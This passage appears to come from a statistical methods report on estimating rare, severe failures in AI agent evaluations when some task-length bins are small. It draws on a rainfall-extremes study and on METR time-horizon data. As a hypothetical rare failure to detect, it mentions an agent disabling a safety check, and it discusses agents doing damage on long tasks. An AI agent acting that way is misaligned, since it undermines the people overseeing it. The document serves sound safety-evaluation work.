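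To measure the effect of sample size alone, they pooled all 1.16 million hourly values, whose 99.9% quantile was 19.5 mm per hour, and drew 1,000 random samples of each of several sizes. In samples of 50 values, the median empirical estimate of that quantile was only 7 mm per hour. The estimates became realistic only in samples of more than about 700. The median parametric estimate did not have this bias, but individual parametric estimates scattered more widely in small samples.

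For any distribution, a sample's maximum usually underestimates the 99.9% quantile when the sample has fewer than 693 observations. The figure of 700 is close to this threshold and has little to do with rain. In the pooled rainfall data, the typical maximum of a 50-hour sample was little more than a third of the true quantile.

At the stations, the empirical rainfall quantiles began to fall at temperatures between 15 and 20 °C, as in earlier studies, while the parametric quantiles kept rising. Boessenkool and colleagues then generated artificial rainfall whose upper quantiles rose steadily with temperature, and gave each bin as many values as the average station had in that bin. The empirical estimates of the 99.9% quantile still levelled off or dropped at around 18 °C, where the number of observations shrinks quickly. Since the artificial data had no physical cause for a drop, the sample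 sizes must have produced it.

### Could small samples explain the earlier studies?

The simulation proves that small samples can create a drop like the one in the real data, but not that they did so in earlier studies. The choice of bins in those studies suggests that something else also contributed. Boessenkool and colleagues list the bins and digitise the 99% quantiles from several studies, all of which show rainfall rising and then falling as temperature increases.

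| Study and region | Bin width | Observations per bin | Estimate of the 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg and others (2009), western Europe | 2 °C | at least 300 | tail model |
| Hardwick Jones and others (2010), Australia | variable | median 233 | empirical |
| Lenderink and others (2011), Hong Kong and the Netherlands | 2 °C | at least 200 | empirical and tail model |
| Utsumi and others (2011), Japan | variable, 2 °C on average | at least 150 | presumably empirical |
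| Berg and Haerter (2013), Germany | 5 °C | at least 300 | presumably empirical |

The Australian and Japanese studies varied the width of their bins so that each held roughly the same number of observations. If every bin has the same number, sample size cannot make the hottest one look milder than the rest. A hot bin must be wider to collect enough observations, so it mixes very hot hours with warm ones. That could flatten a rise but not turn it into a fall, because every hour in the hottest bin is still hotter than every hour in the bin below. Boessenkool and colleagues mention the near-equal counts in a figure caption but do not discuss them in their conclusions.

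The choice of quantile also weakens their case. Their main results are for the 99.9% quantile, where 150 or 300 observations are far too few. The table concerns the 99% quantile, which the largest of 69 observations is more likely than not to exceed. All five studies had at least twice that many observations, though for the Australian study this is true of the typical bin. Boessenkool and colleagues also found a smaller gap between their two estimates at lower quantiles. The effective sample sizes are smaller than those in the table because the hours are not independent. A storm that lasts several hours contributes several observations, much as a repeated prompt contributes several responses. But this could explain a drop only if it affected hot bins more than cool ones, and hot weather tends to bring short storms.

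Climate researchers have proposed several physical causes:

- Haerter and Berg suggested that the mix of rain changes with temperature, from widespread steady rain to convective showers.
- Berg and colleagues suggested that the supply of moisture rises more slowly than the air's capacity to hold it.
- Hardwick Jones and colleagues suggested that on hot days the air may not stay saturated for the whole of a rainfall event.

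Boessenkool and colleagues add that, on very warm days, the temperature near the ground may be a poor guide to the temperature at the height where rain forms. They say researchers should not lightly discard such explanations.

An anonymous referee raised the moisture explanation during the journal's public review of the paper, in an *Interactive comment on “Effects of sample size on estimation of rainfall extremes”* (2016). The referee pointed out that in some regions the drop had disappeared when researchers sorted rainfall by dew point instead of air temperature, and argued that because the sample sizes had not changed, a shortage of moisture must have caused the drop. But only the total number of rainy hours stays the same. Sorting them by a different temperature moves some hours into other bins, so the hottest bin may gain or lose observations.

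Boessenkool (2016) replied in an *Interactive comment* that an analysis by dew point was beyond the paper's scope and that sample size "may partly explain" the drop. The published version did use dew point, and the empirical quantiles still fell. This makes a local shortage of moisture a less likely cause at the German stations, but moisture could still contribute, because dew point doesn't measure the water vapour that winds carry in from elsewhere during a long storm.

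In a separate *Interactive comment*, the other referee objected that the conclusions depended heavily on the choice of distribution, software and fitting method. In the draft, some parametric estimates above 20 °C reached about 200 mm per hour, which the referee called unrealistic. The final paper is easier to follow because it uses only one type of tail model and one fitting method. But the artificial rainfall used to test the tail model came from the same family of distributions, so the model was bound to do well. The test is strong evidence that the empirical estimates can show a false decline, but much weaker evidence that real rainfall keeps intensifying above 20 °C.

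The claim in Boessenkool's reply is therefore easier to defend than the paper's conclusion that the drop is "less a physical phenomenon but rather a statistical artifact". Small samples probably exaggerate the fall in the 99.9% quantile, and they may account for all of it at some stations, but they do not explain why the 99% quantile falls in bins with hundreds of observations.

AI evaluators can face the same difficulty, because the property that leaves a bin with few samples may also change the risk. Hot days have less rain, and the rain is of a different kind. Long agent tasks are rarer than short ones and also give the agent more opportunities to do damage. Showing that small samples could have produced a decline therefore does not rule out a real one.

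### Choosing the bins

Narrow bins hold fewer trials, so their worst scores tend to be lower. In the constructed example, if an evaluator split the 2,000 shortest tasks into two bins of 1,000, the typical worst score would fall from 7.97 to 7.27 in each half, even though the agent had not changed. Wide bins hold more trials but mix tasks that may carry different risks. Merging the two longest bins gives 96 trials and a typical worst score of 7.40. This makes the decline less steep, but the evaluator no longer has a separate result for tasks over four hours.

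Equal-count bins remove the effect of unequal sample sizes. Suppose the evaluator sorts all 2,496 trials by task length and divides them into four bins of 624. The first three bins then contain only tasks under ten minutes, and each has a typical worst score of 6.80. The fourth contains the remaining 128 short tasks and all the longer ones, and its typical worst score is 8.51. The binned results now correctly show a rise with task length instead of a decline.

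The equal-count bins still reveal little about the longest tasks. The true 99.9% quantile of the fourth bin is about 8.65, compared with 11.94 for tasks over four hours, which make up only 16 of its 624 trials. Equal counts also don't remove small-sample bias. They make it affect every bin equally if the distributions have a similar shape, but a bin with a heavier tail will still have a larger shortfall. An evaluator can also equalise the counts without moving the boundaries, by drawing random subsamples from the larger bins. Covariates such as language or model version have no natural order, so subsampling or merging may be the only options.

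Evaluators should fix the bin boundaries before they see the failures. Suppose 500 tasks, sorted from shortest to longest, include five failures unrelated to task length. The failures divide the 495 successes into six stretches, one before the first failure, four between failures and one after the last, with an average of 82.5 tasks each. An evaluator who can draw the last boundary anywhere can therefore expect to create a final bin of about 82 tasks with no failures. Searching the whole range is worse, because the longest stretch without a failure holds about 200 tasks on average. The rule of three does not give a valid 95% bound for a stretch chosen because it had no failures.

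This kind of selection can be unintentional. An evaluator might try boundaries at 30, 60 and 90 minutes and keep whichever gives the clearest chart. If the only severe failure happened on a 70-minute task, a boundary at 60 minutes puts it among the long tasks and a boundary at 90 minutes puts it among the short ones. If the conclusion changes with the boundary, it depends on that single failure.

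Overlapping bins can make a decline look better supported than it is. Boessenkool and colleagues moved their 2-degree bins in steps of 0.1 degrees, so each rainy hour appears in about 20 neighbouring bins. This makes the curves smooth, but a drop across 20 neighbouring points may reflect the absence of a single storm.

The scale of the covariate also matters. Evaluators often use bins that double in length, as in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI's summary doesn't give the number of tasks in each bin. A 35% success rate has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points with 100 tasks and about 21 points with 20 tasks.

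Doubling the length of a task does not always make it harder by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for the systems hardly changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Separate bins for 2 to 4, 4 to 8 and 8 to 16 minutes would therefore divide the sample without separating easy tasks from hard ones. This finding is about success on the tasks, and rare failures could follow a different pattern.

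### A thin upper bin in AI testing

The AI evaluations discussed so far include no documented case of a false decline in failure rates or severity. We infer the risk for AI evaluators from the arithmetic and from cases in other fields. But AI evaluations do have bins with so few results that they could produce a false decline.

The 228 tasks that Fithian analysed come from METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI agents complete long tasks. METR records how long each task takes a skilled person and estimates a model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. In its January 2026 release, Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing a report in The Decoder, says that only five tasks take 16 hours or more.

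METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes six runs of each task, so a top bin of the five longest tasks would contain about 30 runs per model. Those runs would give much less information than 30 independent trials, because runs of the same task often have the same result. Among tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, the intraclass correlation would be about 0.67. With the same correlation in the top bin, the 30 runs would give as much information as about seven independent trials.

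METR designed the suite to measure capability, and its time horizons are not failure rates. But an evaluator could use the same runs to look for a rare failure, such as an agent disabling a safety check. If that happened in 0.5% of runs, the evaluator would have an 86% chance of seeing no failures in the top bin's 30 runs, even if all the runs were independent. If no failures appeared, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 9.5% for 30 independent runs and about 35% for an effective sample size of seven.

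METR's capability results depend heavily on a few long tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, attributes the noise partly to the small number of very long tasks. In a March 2026 analysis of its modelling choices, METR (2026) recalculated the estimate without the 34 publicly available tasks, and it fell by 40% to about seven hours. Most of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which the model had done unusually well. Adding long tasks reduced the uncertainty for Claude Opus 4.5, lowering the upper end of its interval from 4.4 times the estimate under the older suite to 2.3 times under Time Horizon 1.1.

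The top bin may also contain tasks that are too short to belong there. People completed only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more under timed conditions, and METR relied on estimated times for the other 26. It calculates that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length, so a task listed at 16 hours could easily take a person five. METR expects most of the longest tasks to be overestimates, because a task is more likely to end up at the top of the list if someone guessed too high. If agents do more damage on longer tasks, including shorter ones will make the damage in the top bin look lower than it should, in addition to any effect of the bin's small size. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around models' time horizons by 14%.

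METR has warned since May 2026 that the Time Horizon 1.1 suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours. On 20 November it published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. The count of five in 228 therefore describes the earlier suite. The longer tasks also create a new top bin. Anyone studying rare failures in it will need to know how many tasks it contains and how many of their lengths METR has measured.

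## Testing a decline and correcting for small bins

When worst scores fall across bins of unequal size, an evaluator can run two quick checks. One cuts every bin to the same number of trials, and the other simulates evaluations in which the bins differ only in size. In the four-bin example of invented agent tasks, both checks show that the falling worst scores are no evidence that long tasks are safer. Correcting the estimates is harder, because every correction relies on data from milder outcomes or other bins, and the estimates will be wrong when a small bin is unlike that data.

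### Equal-size subsampling

The smallest bin in the example holds 16 tasks. The evaluator draws 16 trials at random from each bin, records the worst score in each draw, and repeats this several thousand times. The table shows the typical results.

| Task length | Trials | Median worst score, all trials | Median worst score of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 minutes | 2,000 | 7.97 | 3.16 |
| 10 minutes to 1 hour | 400 | 7.63 | 3.79 |
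| 1 to 4 hours | 80 | 6.84 | 4.55 |
| Over 4 hours | 16 | 5.46 | 5.46 |

When every bin is cut to 16 trials, the decline becomes a rise. But the median worst score of 16 is only about the 95.8% quantile, which in the first bin is roughly the 85th-highest of 2,000 scores. The bins could rank differently at the 99.9% quantile. Leaving out the last bin and cutting the others to 80 trials allows a comparison at the 99.1% quantile. The median worst scores still rise there, from 4.75 to 5.70 to 6.84.

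Repeated draws don't help with the smallest bin, because its only subsample of 16 is the whole bin. Its worst score is a single observation, which falls between 3.1 and 9.9 in 90% of evaluations, so comparing it with the full range of worst scores from the short tasks is better than comparing it with their median alone. If the worst score from the long tasks is 5.46, about 6.6% of 16-trial subsamples from the short tasks will have a worst score at least as bad, which is weak evidence of a rise. If the evaluation includes several runs of each task, the evaluator should subsample whole tasks.

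### Simulating an evaluation with no change

The evaluator can keep the real sample sizes by pooling all 2,496 scores, shuffling them, and dealing them back into bins of 2,000, 400, 80 and 16. Any difference between the new bins is due to chance and bin size, so repeating the shuffle thousands of times shows how large a decline those two causes can produce. The method doesn't assume a particular distribution of severity, but it needs independent trials, so repeated runs of a task must again stay together in the shuffle.

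If severity is exponential and doesn't change with task length, the typical worst score falls by 60% from the first bin to the last. The four-bin example shows a decline of only 31%, and about 92% of evaluations simulated under these assumptions show a decline at least that large. The observed decline is therefore small for bins of these sizes, which is weak evidence that severity rises with task length.

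Data that fit "no change" may fit a dangerous change just as well, so the evaluator should also simulate the smallest rise that would matter. In the four-bin example, with a rise of 20% per bin, the longest tasks still have a milder worst score than the shortest in 84% of evaluations. Since a decline usually appears with or without the rise, the evaluator can't tell the two cases apart from the worst scores alone.

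### An exact test on exceedance rates

Counting the trials above a fixed threshold uses more of the data than looking only at the worst score. Suppose the evaluator sets the threshold at a severity of 5 before the evaluation. In the example, the true share of trials above 5 is 0.67% for the shortest tasks and 5.5% for the longest, so a typical result would be 13 of 2,000 trials for the shortest and 1 of 16 for the longest.

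Fisher's exact test holds the total number of exceedances at 14 and gives the probability that at least one would fall among the 16 long tasks if every trial were equally likely to exceed the threshold. This probability is 10.6%, so the difference isn't significant at the 5% level, even though the long tasks are eight times as likely to exceed the threshold. The test would miss this difference in about 78% of evaluations, including the 40% in which no long task exceeds the threshold.

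A confidence interval shows how little a non-significant result rules out. With 1 failure in 16 long tasks and 13 in 2,000 shorter ones, the exact 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to 77, so the long tasks could be several times safer or dozens of times more dangerous.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, warns against treating a non-significant difference as proof that two models are equivalent. The remedy is to state in advance how large a difference would be negligible and to require the whole confidence interval to fall within that limit. To claim that long tasks are at most twice as dangerous, an evaluator would need the interval's upper limit to be 2 or less.

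A lower threshold makes the test more sensitive. At a severity of 3, the expected counts are about 100 of 2,000 and 3 of 16, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 4.5%. However, the evaluator then learns about milder outcomes. The evaluator must still choose the threshold before seeing the scores, because trying several and reporting the most convenient one invalidates the p-value.

### Fitting a tail model

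Estimating the 99.9% quantile of a thin bin requires a tail model. The usual approach is to choose a high threshold u and study the excesses, the amounts by which scores pass it. Janotti, Pedroso de Lima and Henriques-Rodrigues (2026), in *Intensity-Based Estimation of Extreme Value Models for Highly Censored Data*, review the theorem behind this approach. For many distributions, if the threshold is high enough, the excesses approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. The chance that an excess is greater than y is

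(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The scale σ sets the size of the excesses, and the shape ξ describes how quickly large ones become rare. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and has no upper limit. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, no excess can be greater than σ/|ξ|.

Let ζ be the share of trials above the threshold. To score above x, a trial must pass the threshold and then have an excess greater than x − u, so

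P(score > x) = ζ × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Setting this probability to 1 − p and solving for x gives the p-quantile:

x = u + (σ/ξ) × [(ζ/(1 − p))^ξ − 1].

For an exponential tail, this becomes u + σ × ln(ζ/(1 − p)).

The bin of 80 tasks lasting one to four hours has a mean severity of 1.44 and a true 99.9% quantile of 9.95. A threshold of 3.32 leaves 10% of trials above it, or eight on average. In an exponential distribution, excesses over any threshold have the same mean as the original scores, so these excesses also average 1.44. If the evaluator knows that the tail is exponential, the estimate is 3.32 + 1.44 × ln 100, or 9.95 on average. The worst score in this bin is typically only 6.84, so the tail model removes the small-sample bias that comes from using the worst score as the estimate.

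Using only eight excesses gives the quantile estimate a large standard error. The average of eight exponential excesses has a standard error of 1.44/√8, or 0.51, and multiplying by ln 100 gives about 2.3 for the quantile. Even if the eight excesses average exactly 1.44, the 95% interval for the quantile runs from 7.0 to 18.7. An evaluator who was sure that all 80 scores were exponential could halve the standard error to 1.1 by using every score. But tail models leave out the mild scores because those may follow a different distribution from the severe ones.

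It is optimistic to assume the shape is known in advance. With eight excesses and a true shape of zero, the standard error of an estimated shape is about 0.35. If the scale stays at 1.44, the quantile is 19.8 with a shape of 0.35 and 6.6 with a shape of −0.35. When the evaluator estimates both parameters, the large-sample formula gives the quantile a standard error of about 3.9, but eight excesses are too few for that formula to be reliable. Chernozhukov and colleagues recommend at least 30 observations beyond the threshold for estimating the shape. With 30, the standard error of the shape is still about 0.18.

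The 16 longest tasks are too few for a usable fit. On average only 1.6 of them exceed the bin's true 90% quantile, and in about half of evaluations at most one does, which isn't enough to determine the two parameters of the generalised Pareto distribution. To get eight excesses, the evaluator would have to lower the threshold to the median and assume that the distribution describes the whole upper half of the scores. Even if it did, the estimate of a quantile of 11.94 would have a large-sample standard error of about 8.9.

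### L-moments and maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood picks the scale and shape that make the observed excesses most probable. L-moments instead match averages of ranked values. The first L-moment, λ₁, is the mean, and the second, λ₂, is half the average gap between two randomly chosen values. For a generalised Pareto distribution, λ₁ is σ/(1 − ξ) and λ₂ is σ/((1 − ξ)(2 − ξ)). Dividing one by the other gives

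ξ = 2 − λ₁/λ₂ and σ = λ₁ × (1 − ξ).

Suppose the eight excesses are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2, 1.7, 2.5 and 4.4. Their mean is 1.44 and half the average gap between pairs is 0.81, so the estimated shape is 0.22 and the scale is 1.13. With the threshold at 3.32, the estimated 99.9% quantile is 12.2. If the largest excess were 3.4 instead of 4.4, that change in a single trial would lower the shape to 0.07 and the quantile to 10.0.

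In a supplement to their rainfall paper, Boessenkool and colleagues compared maximum likelihood and L-moments on random samples from their German records. In small samples, maximum likelihood underestimated the 99.9% quantile more than L-moments did. Different programs could also give different answers for the same method. The maximum-likelihood programs differed considerably in samples of fewer than 100 hours, which leave fewer than ten excesses above a 90% threshold.

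According to the supplement, this bias could explain why some earlier studies found a drop in heavy rain at high temperatures even though they used tail models. The bias seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in the hottest bins of the supplement's own station results, maximum likelihood gave only slightly lower estimates than L-moments, and both differed markedly from the falling empirical quantiles.

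L-moment estimates depend more on the threshold than maximum-likelihood estimates do. In the rainfall data, most moment-based estimates rose with the threshold, while the maximum-likelihood estimates hardly changed. The L-moment R package lmomco had almost no small-sample bias and gave stable results for thresholds above the 80% quantile. Boessenkool and colleagues preferred it for that reason, but they tested it only on rainfall. L-moments also require a finite mean, so they can't detect a tail with a shape above 1, where the average excess is infinite.

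### Checking the tail model

Zhou's study of toxic text shows how easily a tail model can mislead an AI evaluator. Four open models each completed 30,000 prompts, and the Detoxify classifier estimated the probability that each completion was toxic. Zhou asked whether models with similar average and worst-case toxicity could still differ in tail shape.

In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to the inputs of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B seemed to make its tail heavier, raising the estimated shape from 0.69 to 0.97. Each estimate came from 100 excesses, and the difference of 0.28 has a standard error of about 0.25. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916. The tail model had passed a goodness-of-fit test in every pilot condition, so the test did not reveal that the difference was due to chance. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.10 between two light-tailed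 models with 80% power requires at least 1,570 excesses from each, or about 31,400 prompts with a threshold at the 95% quantile.

The choice of scale also affects the shape. On the probability scale, the shapes for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21, and the tail model fitted badly for three of them. After Zhou converted the probabilities to log-odds and raised the threshold to the 99% quantile, the tail model fitted all four and the shapes fell to between −0.18 and 0. Zhou attributes the heavy tails to the upper limit of the probability scale, since many toxic completions score close to 1. But the change of scale can have this effect even without a limit, because a small probability is roughly the exponential of its log-odds, and exponentiating a variable with an exponential tail gives one with a heavy tail. Evaluators should therefore choose a severity scale for its meaning, such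 as files lost or money spent, before testing whether the tail is heavy.

A third problem is the choice of threshold. As Janotti and colleagues explain, a low threshold includes scores that the tail model doesn't fit, while a high one leaves few excesses. When Zhou compared all pairs of models at five thresholds, one pair passed the other tests for a difference in shape, but only at the 97% quantile. Zhou rejected that result under a rule that the estimated shape must change by no more than 0.05 when the threshold moves by two percentage points. The rule is strict enough that a correct tail model could fail it by chance, since even with 300 excesses above the 99% quantile, the shape estimate has a standard error of about 0.06. But the rule guards against reporting only the most favourable threshold.

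Zhou concludes that tail shape added no useful information in this setting, but the evidence is limited because only one pair of models had averages similar enough for a fair comparison. The tail shapes of that pair differed by 0.095, just below the minimum of 0.10, and Zhou's procedure detects a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time.

Zhou also scored the same completions by their improbability under Qwen2.5-3B, one of the four language models. With these scores, the tail model failed the goodness-of-fit test for all four. Some of the highest scores went to snippets of code, website boilerplate and stray end markers, which have little in common with ordinary prose. Agent failures could also be a mixture of different kinds. If careless clean-up commands cause most lost files, but a rare command that wipes a disk causes the worst losses, the moderate losses will reveal little about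 the worst ones.

### Sharing a tail shape across bins

An evaluator can get a steadier estimate of the shape by assuming it is the same in every bin. *covXtreme* (Towe, Ross and colleagues, 2024) presents software that does this for ocean storms, whose severity varies with direction and season. The program sets a separate threshold in each bin, fits one shape to all bins, and lets the scale vary smoothly between them. It chooses the amount of smoothing by testing how well the model predicts data left out of the fit.

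In the four-bin example, setting the threshold at each bin's 90% quantile gives about 250 excesses across the four bins. Estimating a single shape parameter from all of them gives a standard error of about 0.06, compared with 0.35 from the 80-task bin alone. The quantile estimate for the 80-task bin is then nearly as precise as if the shape were known.

Towe and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions reduce variance but may introduce bias. About 200 of the 250 excesses come from the shortest tasks, so those tasks largely determine the shared shape. If the tail for tasks of one to four hours had a shape of 0.5, with the same threshold and scale, the true 99.9% quantile would be 29.2. A shared shape near zero would instead give an estimate of about 10, with a misleadingly narrow interval.

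### Quantile regression

Quantile regression fits a curve for a chosen quantile across the whole range of task lengths, without sorting trials into bins. For the 99.9% quantile, the penalty is 0.999 for each unit a score lies above the curve and 0.001 for each unit it lies below. The total penalty is lowest when roughly one trial in 1,000 lies above the curve. Every trial contributes to the fit, and the result does not depend on a choice of bin boundaries.

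But the line still depends on how many trials lie beyond it. Chernozhukov and colleagues suggest dividing the expected number of such trials by the number of coefficients in the model. Their limits for a single quantile then apply to the result: about 30 for ordinary confidence intervals, or 15 to 20 with continuous covariates, and at least 1 for the estimate itself. For a straight line fitted to the 2,496 agent tasks, the figures are:

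| Quantile | Trials expected beyond it | Per coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 125 | 62 |
| 99% | 25 | 12 |
| 99.9% | 2.5 | 1.2 |

Ordinary intervals are reasonable at the 95% quantile, but the 99.9% quantile is close to the point where the estimate breaks down. Giving the 16 longest tasks their own coefficient would bring back the small-bin problem, because the coefficient would depend on only those tasks, and fewer than one of them is expected to lie beyond even the 95% quantile.

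Extreme-value quantile regression estimates very extreme quantiles by extrapolating from less extreme ones. In an exponential tail, each halving of the share of outcomes beyond the quantile adds the same amount to the quantile. In a tail with shape ξ, each halving adds 2^ξ times as much as the one before. The evaluator can therefore fit lines at the 90% and 95% quantiles, measure the gap between them, estimate the shape, and extend the pattern to 99.9%. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the 95% quantile is 3.00 and each halving adds 0.69. Going from 5% to 0.1% takes about 5.64 halvings, which gives the correct 99.9% quantile of 6.91.

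Chernozhukov and colleagues apply both versions to 1,738 daily returns on Citigroup shares, with seven coefficients. They study large losses, using the return that only 0.5% of days fall below. About nine days should fall below this quantile, or 1.2 per coefficient. Ordinary quantile regression estimates that a 1% fall on the previous day lowers the quantile by 2.2 percentage points, while the extrapolated version gives 4.8. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the method, and the comparison doesn't show which is right. In the tails, the ordinary intervals were also often narrower than those based on extreme value theory.

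Extrapolation assumes that the tail has the same shape at every value of the covariate, just as sharing a shape across bins does. Both versions also depend on the chosen curve. In the four-bin example, a straight line through the true quantiles of the first two bins would predict 11.05 for the longest tasks, only 7% below the true value of 11.94. The error could be far larger if an agent suddenly became dangerous after four hours, because nearly all the data come from shorter tasks.

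### Partial pooling of failure rates

An evaluator can estimate each bin's failure rate separately, which gives noisy results in bins with few samples, or combine all the bins, which hides any differences between them. Partial pooling is a compromise that moves each bin's estimate towards the overall pattern, and moves the estimates for the smallest bins the most. *Knowing When to Stop* recommends it for language-model evaluations because it gives more stable results than either extreme, particularly when sample sizes are uneven.

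The simplest version gives every bin's failure rate the same beta prior. A prior with a mean of 0.5% and the weight of 200 trials acts as if each bin had one extra failure and 199 extra successes. A bin with k failures in n trials then has an estimated rate of

(k + 1) / (n + 200).

With 10 failures in 2,000 trials, the estimate stays at 0.50%, but with one failure in 16, it falls from 6.25% to 0.93%. A full hierarchical model estimates the prior's mean and weight from the bins. It pools the bins strongly when their rates are similar and keeps each estimate closer to the bin's observed rate when they differ a lot.

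In an example from *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), with three tasks of 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions, a hierarchical model reduces the extra variability that comes from the smallest task. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) developed *HiBayES*, a general framework for such models, at the UK's AI Security Institute.

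*HiBayES* is also available as open-source software, which *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* uses to compare hierarchical models with the cluster bootstrap. On an agent benchmark, the hierarchical estimates of how much reasoning helped were four times less sensitive to which data the analysis included. Stability is an advantage, but pooling would make estimates more stable even if it moved an unusual bin's estimate in the wrong direction.

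Researchers can also pool across prompts instead of tasks. Tironi and colleagues estimated how much a model's accuracy varies with the wording of its instructions. With 300 observed answers on the MMLU knowledge test, their beta mixture estimated the distribution of scores across prompts with an average error of 3.7 percentage points, compared with 8.5 points for another method that used only whether answers were right or wrong. A method that used more information about the prompts did better on one of the three benchmarks and on MMLU with larger samples. An accurate overall distribution doesn't identify the worst prompt, and a low average error is weak evidence of accuracy in the far tail.

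### Logistic regression for rare failures

Logistic regression describes how the failure rate p changes with a covariate, such as task length, by fitting a straight line to the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). All trials affect the fitted line, so the few failures among short tasks also influence the estimate for long ones.

King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, show that ordinary logistic regression can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events, and they recommend corrections. In a model with no covariates, the estimated log-odds are too low on average by about 1/(2np), where np is the expected number of failures. This bias is about 0.04 with 12 expected failures and 0.25 with two. Because it depends on the number of failures and not only on how rare they are, it would be very small with 1,000 failures in a million trials.

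A worse problem, called separation, occurs when a category contains no failures. If the model has a separate coefficient for tasks over four hours and none of those tasks fails, maximum likelihood drives that coefficient towards minus infinity and the estimated rate to zero. Firth's method keeps the coefficient finite by multiplying the likelihood by a penalty that favours less extreme probabilities. Statistical Horizons' *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* recommends the method because it is much faster than exact logistic regression, and suggests using it at any sample size.

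Firth's method doesn't solve the small-bin problem. When every bin has its own coefficient, it gives the smoothed rate (k + 1/2)/(n + 1), so among bins with no failures, the smaller ones get higher estimated rates. The method is more useful in a model with an intercept and a single slope for task length, but it still adds about one failure to the predicted total. That hardly matters with 100 observed failures, but with two it raises the average predicted rate by about half.

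A slope also needs an interval. Suppose the four bins have 10, 2, 0 and 0 failures, a typical result for an agent that fails 0.5% of the time at every task length. If the evaluator numbers the bins from 0 to 3 and fits an ordinary logistic regression, the slope is negative, but its approximate 95% interval includes a large rise. The odds of failure on the longest tasks could be anywhere from less than a hundredth of the odds on the shortest to about 18 times as high.

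### How pooling can hide a dangerous bin

Now suppose the agent fails on 10% of tasks longer than four hours but still fails on about 0.5% of shorter ones. The four bins might show 10, 2, 0 and 2 failures. The table compares five estimates for the longest tasks. The two partially pooled estimates use a prior mean of 0.5%.

| Method | Estimated failure rate over four hours |
|---|---|
| That bin alone | 12.5% |
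| Partial pooling, prior worth 20 trials | 5.8% |
| Logistic regression with one slope | 3.5% |
| Partial pooling, prior worth 200 trials | 1.4% |
| All bins combined | 0.56% |

The methods that use data from the shorter tasks all underestimate the true rate of 10%. With the stronger prior, the 95% Bayesian interval has an upper limit of 3.3%, so it excludes the true rate. The Clopper–Pearson interval from the 16 trials is wide, at 1.6% to 38%, but it contains the true rate.

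The two failures might lead a hierarchical model to pool the bins less strongly. But four bins provide little evidence about how much failure rates vary between them, so the result can depend on the evaluator's assumptions about that variation. Refitting the model with several assumptions is worthwhile because it shows whether the thin bin's estimate depends on them. The evaluator can also calculate how likely the thin bin's result would be if its failure rate matched the others. At a failure rate of 0.5%, only 0.3% of bins with 16 trials would have two or more failures, so the evaluator has good reason to doubt that the long tasks have the same failure rate as the rest.

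That warning appears only if the sample contains failures. An agent with a 10% failure rate completes 16 tasks without a failure 18.5% of the time. After such a run, the prior worth 200 trials would give an estimate of 0.46% and a 95% Bayesian upper bound of 1.4%, while the bound from the 16 trials alone would be 17%. The difference comes entirely from the assumption that long tasks resemble short ones. If the evaluator has no separate grounds for that assumption, any safety claim should give precedence to the upper bound from the 16 trials alone.

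Letting the prior mean rise with task length may help, because the model then pulls the estimates for small bins towards a trend instead of a flat average. But a trend estimated from short tasks can't reveal a danger that begins only after four hours. The most direct remedy is to run more long tasks. If 300 independent long tasks produced no failures, the upper bound would be about 1% without any pooling.

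### Choosing a method

The numbers in the table are rough guides and assume independent trials.

| Method | Data needed | Main assumption | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-size subsampling | A smallest bin large enough to reach a useful quantile | The quantile it reaches is relevant to the worst outcomes | Bins change order as the subsample size changes |
| Simulation under no change | Every score and the real bin sizes | Trials are interchangeable if the bins don't differ | A simulated rise produces the same pattern |
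| Exact test on exceedance rates | Enough trials in the thin bin to expect several exceedances | The evaluator fixed the threshold in advance | The interval allows both a large fall and a large rise |
| Generalised Pareto tail model | At least 30 excesses, and over 1,000 per group to compare shapes | Moderate and extreme outcomes follow the same tail | The estimate moves with the threshold or the fitting method |
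| Quantile regression | 15 to 30 trials beyond the quantile per coefficient | The chosen curve holds across the covariate | Ordinary and extreme-value intervals disagree |
| Extreme-value quantile regression | About 30 trials per coefficient beyond a less extreme quantile | The tail shape is the same at every covariate value | Direct and extrapolated estimates disagree |
| Partial pooling | Several bins, preferably many | Thin bins resemble the others or follow their trend | A thin bin's estimate moves with the strength of the prior |
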